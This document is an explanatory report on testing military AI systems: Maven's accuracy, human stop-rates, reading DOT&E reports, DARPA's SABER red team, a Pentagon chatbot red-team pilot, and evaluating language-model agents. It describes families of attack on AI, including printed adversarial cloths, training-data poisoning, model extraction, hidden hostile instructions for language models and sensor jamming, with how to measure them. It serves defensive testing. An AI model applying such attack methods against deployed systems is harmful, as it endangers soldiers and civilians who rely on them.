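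Reducing over-reliance can also harm the mission. Suppose the army warns its analysts not to trust the model, and they accept only 15 of the 480 wrong marks but reject 100 of the 320 correct ones. Wrong reports fall by half, but the unit finds only 55% of the enemy's vehicles, well below the two thirds the army wanted.

### What the Maven figures can show

The 2024 accuracy figures for Maven, 60% for the software and 84% for human analysts, come from evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to War on the Rocks. The figures don't show how analysts perform with the software, so they can't establish whether it makes targeting worse or whether having a person check its output prevents that.

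Suppose the team settles on either the software's answer or the one the analyst would have given alone for each object. If the software and the analyst make mistakes independently, both are right on about 50% of objects and at least one is right on about 94%. The team's score could then fall anywhere between those two figures, depending on how often it chose the right answer when the two disagreed. If their mistakes are not independent, the score could be anywhere from 44% to 100%. The published figures are therefore compatible with software that helps analysts a great deal and with software that badly misleads them.

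A single accuracy figure also leaves out time and false alarms. Software that is right 60% of the time may be very useful for a first sweep of a large area if it takes a second per picture and an analyst takes a minute. It would be much less useful if every mistake took up five minutes of an analyst's time.

The figures are now mainly of historical interest. According to War on the Rocks, no newer results are public, so nobody outside the program can tell whether the gap has changed. The system has also changed. In the campaign against Iran, American forces used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise targets. A 2024 score for recognising objects is almost no evidence of how well a language model ranks targets in 2026.

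A new test would need a realistic pace. Intelligence officials have set a goal of using Maven to make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, so a test with no time limit would be a poor guide to their performance in the field.

### Test whether a person can stop the system

Time pressure has different consequences when a system acts unless somebody stops it. The targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes an expected move towards AI that initiates actions while people monitor it. According to Bloomberg's account, published by NDTV, the doctrine also describes how the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use. An official said the department's AI does not autonomously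 select or strike targets, so the change is mainly relevant to future systems.

The original drone example, with marks in random order, shows what such a change could do. The model produces 78 marks, and the analyst has time to check 40. At present the other 38 are not reported, so the unit misses about nine real vehicles. Suppose the army changes the software so that every mark goes to the commander after 20 minutes unless the analyst has rejected it. The 38 unchecked marks then become reports, and about 29 of them are wrong. The model and the analyst are no worse than before, but the analyst's lack of time now produces false reports as well as delays.

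A test of monitoring should therefore measure how often the person stops a wrong action before it takes effect. This is the product of three probabilities:

chance of stopping a wrong action = chance of checking it in time × chance of recognising the mistake × chance that the stop command works

For the drone, the analyst checks 51% of marks in time and recognises 94% of the wrong ones among those checked. If the stop command works 95% of the time, the analyst stops only about 46% of wrong reports. The army could raise the first rate by giving each analyst fewer marks, the second by improving the training and the screen, and the third by making the radio link more reliable. Testers should try the stop command under jamming, since an enemy would have good reason to block it.

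Testers should also count how often the analyst stops a correct action. Otherwise, an analyst who stops everything would get a perfect score. Testers should place some errors at unpredictable times late in a long shift, because someone who has watched 500 correct actions in a row may not be paying much attention to the next one.

### Reading the test report

The department's instruction requires a test report to cover the test conditions, data collection method, limitations, data, evaluation and recommendations. For programs on the oversight list, the operational test agency and DOT&E each analyse the data independently, so a reader may have two reports to compare. If their conclusions differ, it helps to check first whether both analyses included the same flights.

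A reader with little time should look for the results for each condition before the overall score. In the drone's test, a mission succeeds if the unit finds at least two thirds of the vehicles in time. The report might contain the following results.

| Condition | Successful missions | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in the open | 19 of 20 | 95% | 75% to 99.9% |
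| Vehicles under nets | 11 of 20 | 55% | 32% to 77% |
| All missions | 30 of 40 | 75% | 59% to 87% |
| Snow | None flown | Unknown | Unknown |

The confidence interval is the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the results. If the army requires 70%, the overall rate of 75% does not show that the drone meets the requirement, because a drone with a true rate of only 65% would do at least that well about 12% of the time. The test has not shown that the drone falls short either. The army can pay for more missions or accept the risk.

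The overall rate also depends on the mix of missions the testers chose to fly, and here half were over nets. If the enemy put 90% of its vehicles under nets, and the same share of missions encountered nets, the expected success rate would be 59%.

Readers should also check whether the testers left out any flights, and why. Suppose the drone flew 46 missions and the report excludes six as "aborted". Excluding them may be harmless if a thunderstorm over the airfield caused the aborts, but if the drone's own radio failed each time, the fairer success rate is 30 out of 46, or 65%.

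A test's limitations deserve as much attention as its results, because each one weakens a particular claim. DOT&E listed some common limitations for the 2025 fiscal year, including safety restrictions, networks that were off-limits to cyber testers and unvalidated simulations. If the drone's report lists off-limits networks, the army should put little weight on any claim that the system survives a cyberattack. Testers can sometimes fill a gap with a good simulation. The F-35 fighter had to be tested against dense enemy defences that testers could not stage in the open air, and DOT&E credited a simulation with making an adequate test possible.

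DOT&E judges whether the test was adequate separately from whether the system works, and either can be true without the other. If a report reaches no verdict because the data were too thin, it gives no reason for confidence in the system.

A test verdict is also different from a decision to buy or field a system. The F-35 again illustrates this, though the example isn't about AI. According to DOT&E, the services agreed to start accepting aircraft with new hardware and a reduced version of the software, which lacked some combat capabilities that older aircraft already had. By the end of September 2025 they had received 158 aircraft in the new configuration, none of them combat-capable. The services may have had good reasons to accept the aircraft, but their decision isn't evidence that the aircraft were ready to fight.

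Leaders can reasonably field a system that has done badly in some conditions if soldiers need it and have nothing better. The army could issue the drone for use over open ground while the developer works on the problem with nets. The army would need to tell units about the 55%, or a commander may see nothing on the screen and assume that nobody is in the wood.

### What DOT&E has published on AI-enabled programs

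DOT&E published 28 evaluations of individual systems in the 2025 fiscal year. In ten of them it lacked the data for a full assessment of effectiveness, suitability or survivability. It judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 cases, partially adequate in six and inadequate in four. The table shows its verdicts on the systems.

| Quality | Favourable verdicts, fiscal 2025 | Favourable verdicts, previous nine years |
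|---|---|---|
| Operationally effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Operationally suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

The results for effectiveness and suitability look worse than in earlier years, but with so few systems the difference could be due to chance. Four out of eleven is compatible with a long-run rate from 11% to 69%. The mix of systems also changes from year to year.

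These totals cover all kinds of equipment, and the summary does not separate out AI-enabled systems. The contents list has no entry titled Maven or Collaborative Combat Aircraft (the Air Force's program for uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters), though entries under other names may well cover systems with AI components. DOT&E also completed a report for the Senate Armed Services Committee on testing whether AI systems survive attack, but the summary includes only its title.

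The AI manual took effect more than two months after fiscal 2024 ended, and DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for that year describes it as forthcoming. Any AI-enabled system that DOT&E assessed that year was therefore tested before the manual's rules applied, so those assessments cannot show how the manual works in practice.

The totals are still somewhat useful to someone buying an AI-enabled system. Common problems DOT&E found in 2025 included immature software, poor network connections, badly designed interaction between people and systems, and insufficient training. The drone could fail for any of these reasons even if its model recognised every truck.

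## Planning, running and scoring a red-team exercise

The soldiers who play the enemy in an operational test hide their trucks the way most enemies would. An army uses a red team to find out what a more determined enemy could do, such as one who has recovered a crashed drone and studied its AI model. A red team's results are easy to misread because people who search hard for failures nearly always find some.

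### Three activities with one name

To military staffs, a "red team" is a group of colleagues who argue against a plan. Such a group might ask why an enemy that knows the drone flies only in daylight would move its trucks by day. The group produces an argument, which doesn't require a drone.

In network security, a red team attacks computers. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of a red team as a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation's security. For the drone, this team might try to break into the analyst's laptop. If it got in, the army would learn that an enemy could read or alter its pictures, but not how the model handles a disguised truck.

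An AI red team attacks the parts of a system that depend on a model. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (March 2025) invited companies to help build one for the battlefield. Under the invitation, an attack is in scope if it manipulates the AI's output, even if the attacker does so by hacking or jamming. Breaking into a vehicle's computer is therefore in scope if the aim is to alter its model, but not if the aim is to turn the wheels directly.

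This rule keeps a research program focused, but an army also has to worry about the attacks the rule excludes, since an enemy will use whichever route is easiest. If one team tests the laptop and another tests the model, someone has to check whether a break-in on the laptop would let an attacker change the training photographs. Nathaniel Bastian, SABER's program manager, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that attention had focused too much on the model and that testers had to consider the whole pipeline around it.

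### Red-teaming as one part of testing

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American critical infrastructure, considers AI red-teaming part of a wider testing process. Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, define it as a third-party safety and security evaluation of an AI system. They treat it as part of AI testing, which is itself part of software testing, a field with more than four decades of practice. One of their examples is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in the 1980s. The fault appeared only when operations ran in the wrong order. Such faults are often hard to reproduce, so testers had to deal with unpredictable failures long before they tested AI models.

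The argument about how to organise the work is convincing, because managers can easily ignore a red team's findings if they are kept apart from the program's main list of faults. But Spring and Bawa go too far in calling all software "fundamentally probabilistic", since an engineer can often remove a fault from ordinary code completely and show why it has gone. Retraining a model usually only makes a failure rarer, and someone has to attack the model again to find out how much rarer.

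Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, compared the department's six phases of network security testing with its arrangements for AI and concluded that AI had no equivalent phases. This is compatible with CISA's view, since a sound general process is little use without people and tools that can apply it to AI. An army can at least follow the order of the network phases. Testers first look for weaknesses with the developer, who may already know that the model struggles on wet soil, and only then attack as an adversary would.

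### Choose the harm and describe the adversary

A red team told to "break the AI" will break whatever is easiest, so the army should first choose a harm to the mission for the team to try to cause. The ranked list of failures in the test plan is a good source. The team might try to get ten trucks past the drone unreported, make the analyst report a farm truck as military, or overwhelm the analyst with false marks.

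The measure used to score a red-team exercise has to match the harm. In SABER's first exercise, the red team is to reduce the average speed of a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a goal. Speed is easy to measure, and a very slow vehicle is often useless. But an attack that sent the vehicle through a minefield at its usual pace might not change its average speed, and a team told only to reduce speed would have no reason to look for one.

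The team then describes the adversary's knowledge, access and resources. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) lists four levels of access that the exercises will use. A white-box team has the model itself, including its weights. A gray-box team has some of this information, such as the type of model. A black-box team can only give the model inputs and observe the outputs, and a hidden-box team presumably can't even do that.

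The army's decisions can depend on how much the results change with the red team's access to the model. Suppose a printed cloth hides a truck on 60% of passes when the team has the drone's model, 25% when it can only query the model, and 5% when it has no access. Keeping the model secret would then help a lot, and the army might want drones to erase it if they crash. If the three figures were 60%, 55% and 50%, secrecy would help very little and the army would need a model that is harder to fool.

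SABER's red team starts without passwords, preinstalled backdoors or model weights. This is realistic, but if the team spends the whole week failing to get in, the army learns nothing about what an attacker could do once inside. A sensible compromise is to have some of the team try to gain access while the others start with it.

The report should also state how much time and money the team had, because a week of work by four people is weak evidence about what a state laboratory could do in a year.

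### Agree the rules and build the team

Before the exercise, the team and the system's owner should agree in writing on:

- which networks, aircraft and radio frequencies the team may attack, and when
- who can stop the exercise, and how to reach them
- how to keep poisoned data and altered models out of the equipment soldiers use
- how to protect personal data
- who may see the findings.

A team that poisons training data should work on a separate copy and destroy the resulting model afterwards, because otherwise the exercise could cause the harm it was meant to prevent. DARPA requires people at the SABER exercises to hold Secret clearances or higher. But the soldiers who fly a drone that has been tested also need to know its weaknesses, so the team should write a version of its findings that they are cleared to read.

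Few people can print a deceptive pattern, break into a database and jam a radio, so SABER combines specialists in physical objects, attacks on AI, hacking and electronic warfare. They work with military operators, who know things that engineers may not, such as how trucks move in a convoy or how an analyst behaves after repeated false alarms. Automated tools can try thousands of small variations overnight, but someone who knows the mission still has to decide whether a result matters. In the long term, Bastian wants a software agent that recommends attacks based on a team's description of the system.

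Red teams in other fields mix skills in the same way. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in which 46 people looked for harmful answers from four AI models. The organisers divided the participants into 12 groups, each with at least one clinical expert.

### Families of attack and what to measure

Bastian's diagram of a battlefield AI system marks eight points of attack, from the scenery in front of a sensor to the link that carries the model's results. Most attacks at these points fall into a few families. This report adds hostile instructions in text, which affect language models, because SABER does not cover those models.

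| Family | What the attacker does | What a defender measures |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs or objects | Changes what the sensor picks up, for example with a printed cloth on a truck | Vehicles found with and without the change, at several distances, angles and light levels |
| Poisoned data | Alters or adds training data so that the next model learns something false | The share of altered items that data checks catch, and performance in each condition after retraining |
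| Extraction | Copies the model or recovers its training data | The time or number of queries it takes, how closely the copy matches, and whether anyone notices |
| Hostile instructions in text | Hides commands in a document that a language model will read | How often the model obeys, and what harm it can do when it does |
| Jammed or false sensor data | Blocks a sensor or feeds it a false signal | The error in the output, the time until someone notices, and whether the system switches to a safe mode |

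Tests of altered objects need a comparison. Suppose the model marks 90 of 100 bare trucks and 54 of the same trucks under a printed cloth. Reporting 46 successful attacks would overstate the result, because the model misses ten of the trucks even when they are bare. If the model marks 81 of the trucks under a plain cloth, the covering itself accounts for nine of the 36 additional misses and the printed pattern for the other 27. The army would need to defend against the pattern and to train the model on more trucks under ordinary covers.

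Viewing angle, glare and weather can all make an altered object less likely to fool an AI system. DARPA makes this point about earlier research, much of which gave the attacker complete control over a single picture. A cloth that fools the system in a laboratory may fail when a drone flies past it in low sun.

Poisoned data can be hard to detect because the damage may be narrow. DARPA gives the example of an attack that makes a model worse in one environment while it still performs well on test ranges. Suppose trucks on wet soil make up 2% of the vehicles in the drone's test dataset, and poisoning cuts the model's recall on them from 80% to 20%. Overall recall falls by only 1.2 percentage points, which most testers would attribute to chance. Testers therefore have to compare the old and new models on each condition separately.

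Extraction matters mostly because an attacker can use the copied model to design attacks on the real drone. How well those attacks work against the drone is a more useful measurement than how often the copy agrees with the drone's model on new pictures. Even a copy that agrees on 95% of them is less of a threat than it seems if attacks designed on it rarely work against the drone.

A system with several sensors may withstand an attack on one of them. DARPA therefore expects SABER's red team to consider effects on multiple sensors, such as the cameras and laser scanner on the ground vehicle. The team should test the sensors together as well as separately, since a model that receives conflicting signals may rely on the wrong one.

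### Log every attempt and grade the findings

Red teams need to log their failed attempts as carefully as their successful ones. Balazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their workshop concentrated on harmful answers and didn't document the adequate ones, so nobody can tell how common the harmful ones were. For each attempt on the drone, the log should include the model version, the attack, the team's level of access, the conditions, the output and what the analyst did. It should also show whether the attempt was a new idea or a variation on an earlier one.

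The team should grade each finding by its effect on the mission. A cloth that hides a truck in 60% of pictures may have little effect, because the drone might photograph the truck ten times as it flies past. If each picture were independent, the cloth would hide the truck in all ten only 0.6% of the time. Successive pictures are rarely independent, so the true figure could be much higher, and the team has to measure whole passes to find it. One poisoned batch of photographs could hide a whole type of truck from every drone at once, which would be a severe finding even if the attack took three weeks to prepare. The report should give the effort separately, because it affects how likely an enemy is to try the attack.

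Grading also has to account for the people in the system. DARPA plans to measure how attacks affect the decisions of a person supervising the AI, and to test how easy the attacks are to detect. A printed cloth might look very odd to the drone's analyst, but if it prevents the AI's mark, the analyst never receives the picture.

### Why a count of findings is not a failure rate

A count of findings can mislead badly, because ten findings could come from 20 attempts or from 20,000, and all ten could be versions of the same weakness. In the workshop on health care, participants reported 18 prompts that led to harmful answers from GPT-4o and between five and nine for each of the other three models, but they had chosen to test GPT-4o more. When the organisers later ran every prompt on every model, many of the faults first found in GPT-4o also appeared in the others, while far fewer of the others'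 faults appeared in GPT-4o. The original count may well have ranked the models the wrong way round.

Finding nothing is also weak evidence if the team made few attempts. A weakness that appears in 2% of independent attempts will not appear in any of 50 attempts about 36% of the time, by the same formula as for flights without a failure.

| How often the weakness appears | Chance it stays hidden through 50 attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it |
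|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

If an attack works 2% of the time, an enemy who can repeat it 500 times will succeed about ten times. Even a low success rate may therefore be unacceptable when the enemy loses nothing by failing. The enemy will probably give up much sooner if each failure exposes a truck to an air strike.

The usual score is the attack success rate, the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) calls it a standard metric. But *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger come from comparing rates that measure different things.

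Two teams can easily report different success rates for the same attack on the same model if they allow different numbers of tries. If the attack works on 5% of tries, a team that tries it once on each target will report 5%, while a team that tries it ten times on each target and counts a success if any try works will report about 40%.

Errors in judging the results can have a similar effect. Suppose ten of 1,000 attempts really succeed, and the scoring software detects all ten but also wrongly counts 3% of the rest as successes. It will report about 40 successes, four times the true number. A person should check at least a sample of the successes and failures, without knowing which system produced them.

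To turn an attack success rate into an estimate of how often the drone would fail in war, testers would have to choose one attack, apply it across a representative sample of flights, and estimate how often the enemy would use it. That last estimate would have to come from intelligence staff, who may not know the answer.

### Turn findings into repeatable tests

A finding is most useful if someone can repeat it after the developer changes the model. The team first tries to reproduce it several times on the same version, then removes details one by one to find out which matter. For example, if the drone misses a truck under a cloth at noon beside a red barn, the team would test it again without the barn. The team can then write a test with fixed inputs, conditions and a pass criterion, such as finding at least 80% of 100 trucks under cloths of that type.

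A test should cover a group of similar attacks, because a single example may stop working by chance. Balazadeh and colleagues repeated their prompts two to four months after the workshop. Many of the faults didn't reappear on other models, and some didn't reappear on the original one. The underlying weakness may have remained, since slightly different wording could produce a very different answer. The organisers therefore sorted their findings into categories, such as invented facts or too much weight on an irrelevant detail, and testers can write new prompts for each.

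After a fix, the team should repeat the old attacks and then design new ones. Suppose the developer retrains the drone's model on pictures of the red team's cloth, and the cloth now hides a truck on 3% of passes instead of 60%. With the same access, time and budget, the team makes a new cloth that works on 45% of passes. The 45% figure is a much better guide to what an enemy could do, and it shows that most of the improvement was limited to one pattern. Testers should also rerun the ordinary tests, because the retrained model may have become worse at finding uncovered trucks. They should keep some of the attacks secret from the developer, as with the test photographs.

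### Decide when to stop

No number of failed attacks proves that a system is secure. A team that makes 149 independent attempts with one cloth and never succeeds can rule out a success rate above 2% for that cloth in those conditions, but it learns very little about other cloths. The army therefore needs to set its stopping rules before the exercise begins. A reasonable rule is to stop once the team has tried every planned combination of harm and access level and a fixed number of further attempts has produced no new serious weakness.

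Two teams that work separately can give a rough idea of how many weaknesses remain to be found. Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses, the other finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The second team has found half of the weaknesses the first team found, so its 15 are perhaps half of the total, which would be 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. If only three were on both lists, the estimate would be 100, with 68 still unknown. The true total is probably higher than the estimate, because both teams will tend to find the easy weaknesses.

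A team may also stop early if it finds a flaw so serious that the army has to redesign the system, since more attacks on the old design would waste money. If the team runs out of time, the report should list the attacks it never tried.

### The pilot on medical chatbots

On 2 January 2025, CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, announced the results of its best-known red-team exercise, and OrangeSlices AI reproduced the announcement in *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran the exercise with the Defense Health Agency and the office that manages military health records systems. More than 200 participants, including clinicians and health analysts, tested three popular language models for summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. They produced over 800 findings of "potential vulnerabilities and biases".

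DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* describes the method in more detail. The participants were volunteers who used fictional cases instead of real patient records and were told to imitate real situations in military medicine. The organisers sensibly hid the models' identities, so participants couldn't favour a familiar name the way participants in the other workshop favoured ChatGPT.

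The design was well suited to finding types of failure that engineers would miss. A clinician can recognise a dangerous summary that reads well to everyone else, and 200 people will think of more situations than a small team. The department reported bias related to demographics, which is a plausible result from such a varied group. The exercise also gave CDAO material for test datasets, which may have been its most valuable product. Perez quoted Matthew Johnson, who led the work for CDAO, calling the program a "pathfinder for generating a mass of testing data".

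The published results don't show how often the models failed, because the department didn't report the number of attempts. The 800 findings are about four per participant. If each participant had 20 exchanges with a model, and each finding came from a different exchange, about 20% of exchanges led to a finding. With 200 exchanges each, the share would be about 2%. Either figure would be the rate among people who were looking for faults.

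Outsiders also can't tell which model did best, how many findings were duplicates, or how many would have harmed a patient. Perez's report began by describing more than 800 "vulnerabilities" without calling them "potential", which makes the result sound firmer than it was. The department called the method adversarial, but its instructions to imitate ordinary medical work suggest that much of the exercise was closer to user testing. That was a reasonable choice, since most military doctors won't be trying to trick a chatbot, but the exercise provides little evidence about how well the models would resist a hostile expert.

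CDAO planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for evaluating future vendors, and to write a playbook for other parts of the department. To measure how often a model fails in routine use, CDAO would need to add ordinary requests drawn at random from doctors' work. Prompts that once caused trouble can be used to compare models on hard cases, but a model could fail many of them and still be safe enough for routine use.

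### SABER and its first exercises

SABER is the main public attempt to build a military AI red team. DARPA's *SABER* says that researchers had not practically demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings, and that the risks to systems in the field "remain largely unknown". DARPA describes the laboratory results as a large upper bound on how well such attacks would work. This is probably right for a single attack that has to work in rain and glare. It is less convincing for an enemy who combines attacks, for example by stealing the model and then printing a cloth designed to fool it. SABER is meant to test such combinations.

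The program lasts 24 months. After four months of preparation, the team attacks a self-driving ground vehicle over nine months, and then spends another nine on autonomous drones with more than one rotor or a single one, known as rotary-wing drones. Each exercise includes four experiments of about a week, in months one, three, six and nine. The team begins with existing tools, and its results in month one become the baseline. It then has to improve on the baseline by 10%, 20% and 40%. DARPA measures the improvement with a score for the red team's effectiveness:

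effectiveness = 1 / (*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*꜀*C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled between zero and one. The weights *θ* sum to one and reflect the importance of each part. A red team scores highly if it does a lot of damage quickly and cheaply.

The score can rise even if the attacks do no more damage. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost. In month one, the attack leaves the vehicle with 80% of its speed, and the attack's time and cost are 0.6 and 0.4. The score is 1 / 0.65, or about 1.54. By month six, the vehicle keeps the same 80% of its speed, but time and cost have both fallen to 0.2. The score is now 2.0, a rise of 30%, which beats the target of 20%. The lower cost matters because more enemies can afford the attack, but an army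 deciding whether to field the vehicle needs to see performance, time and cost separately.

Bastian's slides describe the inverse of the score as a proxy for security risk. In this example the inverse falls from 0.65 to 0.5 as the attack requires fewer resources, so a lower value means a higher risk.

SABER's hypothesis is that a red team with its new tools will assess systems better than a team without them. The planned comparison can't fully test this, because by month nine the team will also know the vehicle far better than it did in month one. A separate team with the same nine months but only the old tools would show how much the new tools contributed. The published schedule includes no such team, perhaps because it would be expensive.

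DARPA has signed contracts but does not appear to have published results by early October 2026. Two DARPA award notices, both titled *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), record $3.9 million for BAE Systems and $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin on 1 February. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the 24 months began in February, the first experiment on the ground vehicle was due around June 2026, and the drone exercise should start around March 2027.

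The public may see only part of the results, since DARPA must approve any publication and much of the work is likely to be secret. The program concentrates on models that interpret sensor data, such as the reconnaissance drone's, and leaves out language models. Bastian expects the methods to transfer to other battlefield systems because the two test vehicles differ in their sensors, viewpoint and movement. But two vehicles are a small sample, so an army would still have to test the methods on its own drone.

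DARPA has also left defending the systems out of the program, although the red team will share feedback with the owners of the systems it attacks. Someone else will have to pay for the fixes and another round of attacks afterwards. An army that hires these contractors for that work should check that none of them is testing its own product, because large defence companies also build the systems that need testing.

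## Testing language models and AI agents

Suppose the army adds the language model that writes up the drone analyst's accepted marks, and also lets the commander type questions to it, such as "What has changed near the bridge since yesterday?" The Pentagon's AI test manual doesn't cover this model. Testers can reuse much of their earlier planning, but recall and precision require each picture to have one correct answer, and a question about a bridge can have dozens of correct answers.

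### Score answers that have no single correct wording

A language model can correctly describe the same scene in different words, such as "Three trucks at the north edge of the wood, two under nets" and "Two netted trucks and one uncovered truck, north tree line." Software that checked for an exact match with a stored answer would fail at least one of these reports. Testers can instead list the facts the commander needs, such as the number, position and time, and check each report for them. They should count invented and omitted facts separately, because an invented truck could lead to a strike on an empty wood, while an omitted one could lead a patrol into an ambush. Two people should also score the same sample independently. If they often disagree, the scoring rules are too vague to use for deciding whether a model passes.

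The commander can type anything, so testers can't list all the inputs in advance. The best source of test questions is probably a random sample of what officers ask during exercises. Testers can add rare but important cases, such as a question about a fourth truck when there were only three, or one that the available reports can't answer. A good model's answer should correct the false premise in the first case and acknowledge the missing information in the second. The test should also include documents containing hidden hostile instructions, which a red team can supply.

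A language model may also answer the same question differently each time. Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. One always gets the same ten wrong, while the other gets every question wrong one time in ten. A single run can't distinguish them. If the testers ask each question ten times, the first model will answer 90 questions correctly every time, and the second only about 35. The army could work around the first model's faults by telling commanders what not to ask, but someone would have to check every answer from the second.

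Repeating a question provides less evidence than asking a new one, so the correction for repeated decisions by one analyst applies here too. If the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.5, asking 20 questions ten times each provides about as much evidence as 36 independent answers, while asking 100 questions twice each provides about as much as 133. Testers should therefore use most of their runs on different questions and repeat a small set many times to measure how much answers to the same question vary.

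If the vendor runs the model on its own computers, an update can change the answers overnight. The test report needs to record the model version, its settings, the standing instructions the army wrote for it and the documents it could search, because a change to any of them can alter the answers. The army can also ask the same control questions every day and investigate when the answers change by more than the usual variation between runs.

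### Agent Network and the promise of rigorous testing

An AI agent is an AI model with tools, memory and a control loop that lets it take many steps towards a goal. The drone's language model would become an agent if the army let it choose where the drone flies next, request reports from other units and store results from the day before. The testers would then have to judge its actions as well as the text it writes.

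The Pentagon is building a much larger system of this kind. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents in its Agent Network program continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The department announced the program in June 2026. It builds on Palantir's command software and Lumbra's technology for coordinating agents. CDAO describes the program's scope as running "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The department says the network does not select or strike targets on its own.

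MeriTalk reported a plan to offer agents through a common network so that units don't each build their own. This should make testing easier, since a few central teams could test each agent thoroughly. But a fault in a shared agent would reach every headquarters that used it.

The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, but it does not appear to have published any results or pass criteria. Testing will be hard. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence official outside the program said that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge. The same article covered an argument by Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, that language models cannot avoid errors on tasks that need more computation than they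 can perform. His argument is a reason for care, but only tests can show how often a particular agent will fail, especially if it can hand calculations to ordinary software.

### What established tests assume

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public examination of the problem. The researchers screened 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. The practices cover eight qualities, from basic performance to security and human-machine teaming, and three stages, from testing components to monitoring after deployment. The researchers then identified eight assumptions about the system behind the practices, sorted them into four groups, and concluded that agents weaken all eight.

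| Group | What established tests assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Can testers specify the system? | They can sort its behaviour into classes and test examples of each | It thinks of actions that nobody listed |
| | They know its inputs when they design the test | It chooses its own sources |
| | The set of connected systems stays fixed | It can gain tools and helper agents after approval |
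| Is the system stable? | Repeated trials are independent samples of the same process | Early differences grow over many steps, and memory carries over |
| | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes while the software version stays the same |
| | The goal stays fixed | It reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Can testers test the parts separately? | A part behaves in the whole system much as it did alone | It now receives free-text messages from other agents |
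| Can people supervise the system? | An operator understands it and has the time and authority to step in | It acts fast, changes with use and delegates work |

The first assumption matters because testers normally group similar cases and test one or two from each group. In one of the study's scenarios, an agent proposes moving two units. One is a maintenance unit that would move between support areas. The other protects the main force and would be moved away an hour before the attack. Both proposals reassign a unit, so a tester who picked one example from that group might pick the maintenance unit and miss the dangerous case.

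According to Richard and colleagues, the main weakness of the assurance case is in its argument, the part that links the evidence to real use. Even if an agent passes every required test and the records are accurate, the results may be weak evidence of how it will behave in the field.

### A shared picture of the sea

In another of the study's scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of all the ships and aircraft around a naval task group. It draws on radar, aircraft, submarine sensors and allied reports, and decides which to query to fill gaps. It carries the picture from one watch, or shift, to the next.

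The agent's choice of sources complicates even a simple experiment. Suppose testers jam the ships' radar on 20 of 40 runs, and the agent identifies 90% of contacts without jamming and 70% with it. On the jammed runs, it relied on hour-old allied reports, according to the logs. The drop may come from the jamming itself or from the agent's poor choice of a substitute source, and the army would fix these in different ways. Testers can separate the two effects by replaying the recorded data with the same sources in both conditions. They still need the original runs, because choosing sources is part of the agent's job. They also need their own record of every ship in the area, because the agent can't report gaps it hasn't detected.

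The agent's memory causes a different problem. Suppose the agent infers at two in the morning that a slow contact is a fishing boat. The officer who takes over at eight reads "fishing boat" and can't tell that no sensor confirmed it. The usual rules don't call for a new test because the software hasn't changed, but the agent is now relying on stored conclusions that it didn't have during the original test. Wiping its memory at every change of watch would restore the tested condition but remove the continuity the navy wanted.

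Testers can measure how much the agent's memory affects its behavior by running the same morning several times, with an empty memory, an accurate one, and one with a planted false label. If the agent keeps the false label for hours after a radar contradicts it, the navy has a serious fault to fix. This is easier if the agent stores the source and time of every item in its memory. According to Richard and colleagues, developers rarely record these details.

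### A campaign plan from several agents

Agent Network probably has more in common with the study's planning scenario. A headquarters gives an agent an objective, and the agent passes parts of the work to three others, which plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. The first agent then combines their answers into options for the commander and keeps revising them as the situation changes.

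Two headquarters that give this system the same information may receive different plans, even if neither has made a mistake. Testers therefore have to judge how much the plans vary as well as how good each one is. Suppose they run the system 30 times from the same starting point, and 24 of the plans meet every essential requirement, but only 15 of those are ready within the hour the commander has. The useful success rate is 50%, even though 80% of the plans are sound. Differences between sound plans could also matter if two headquarters have to act together.

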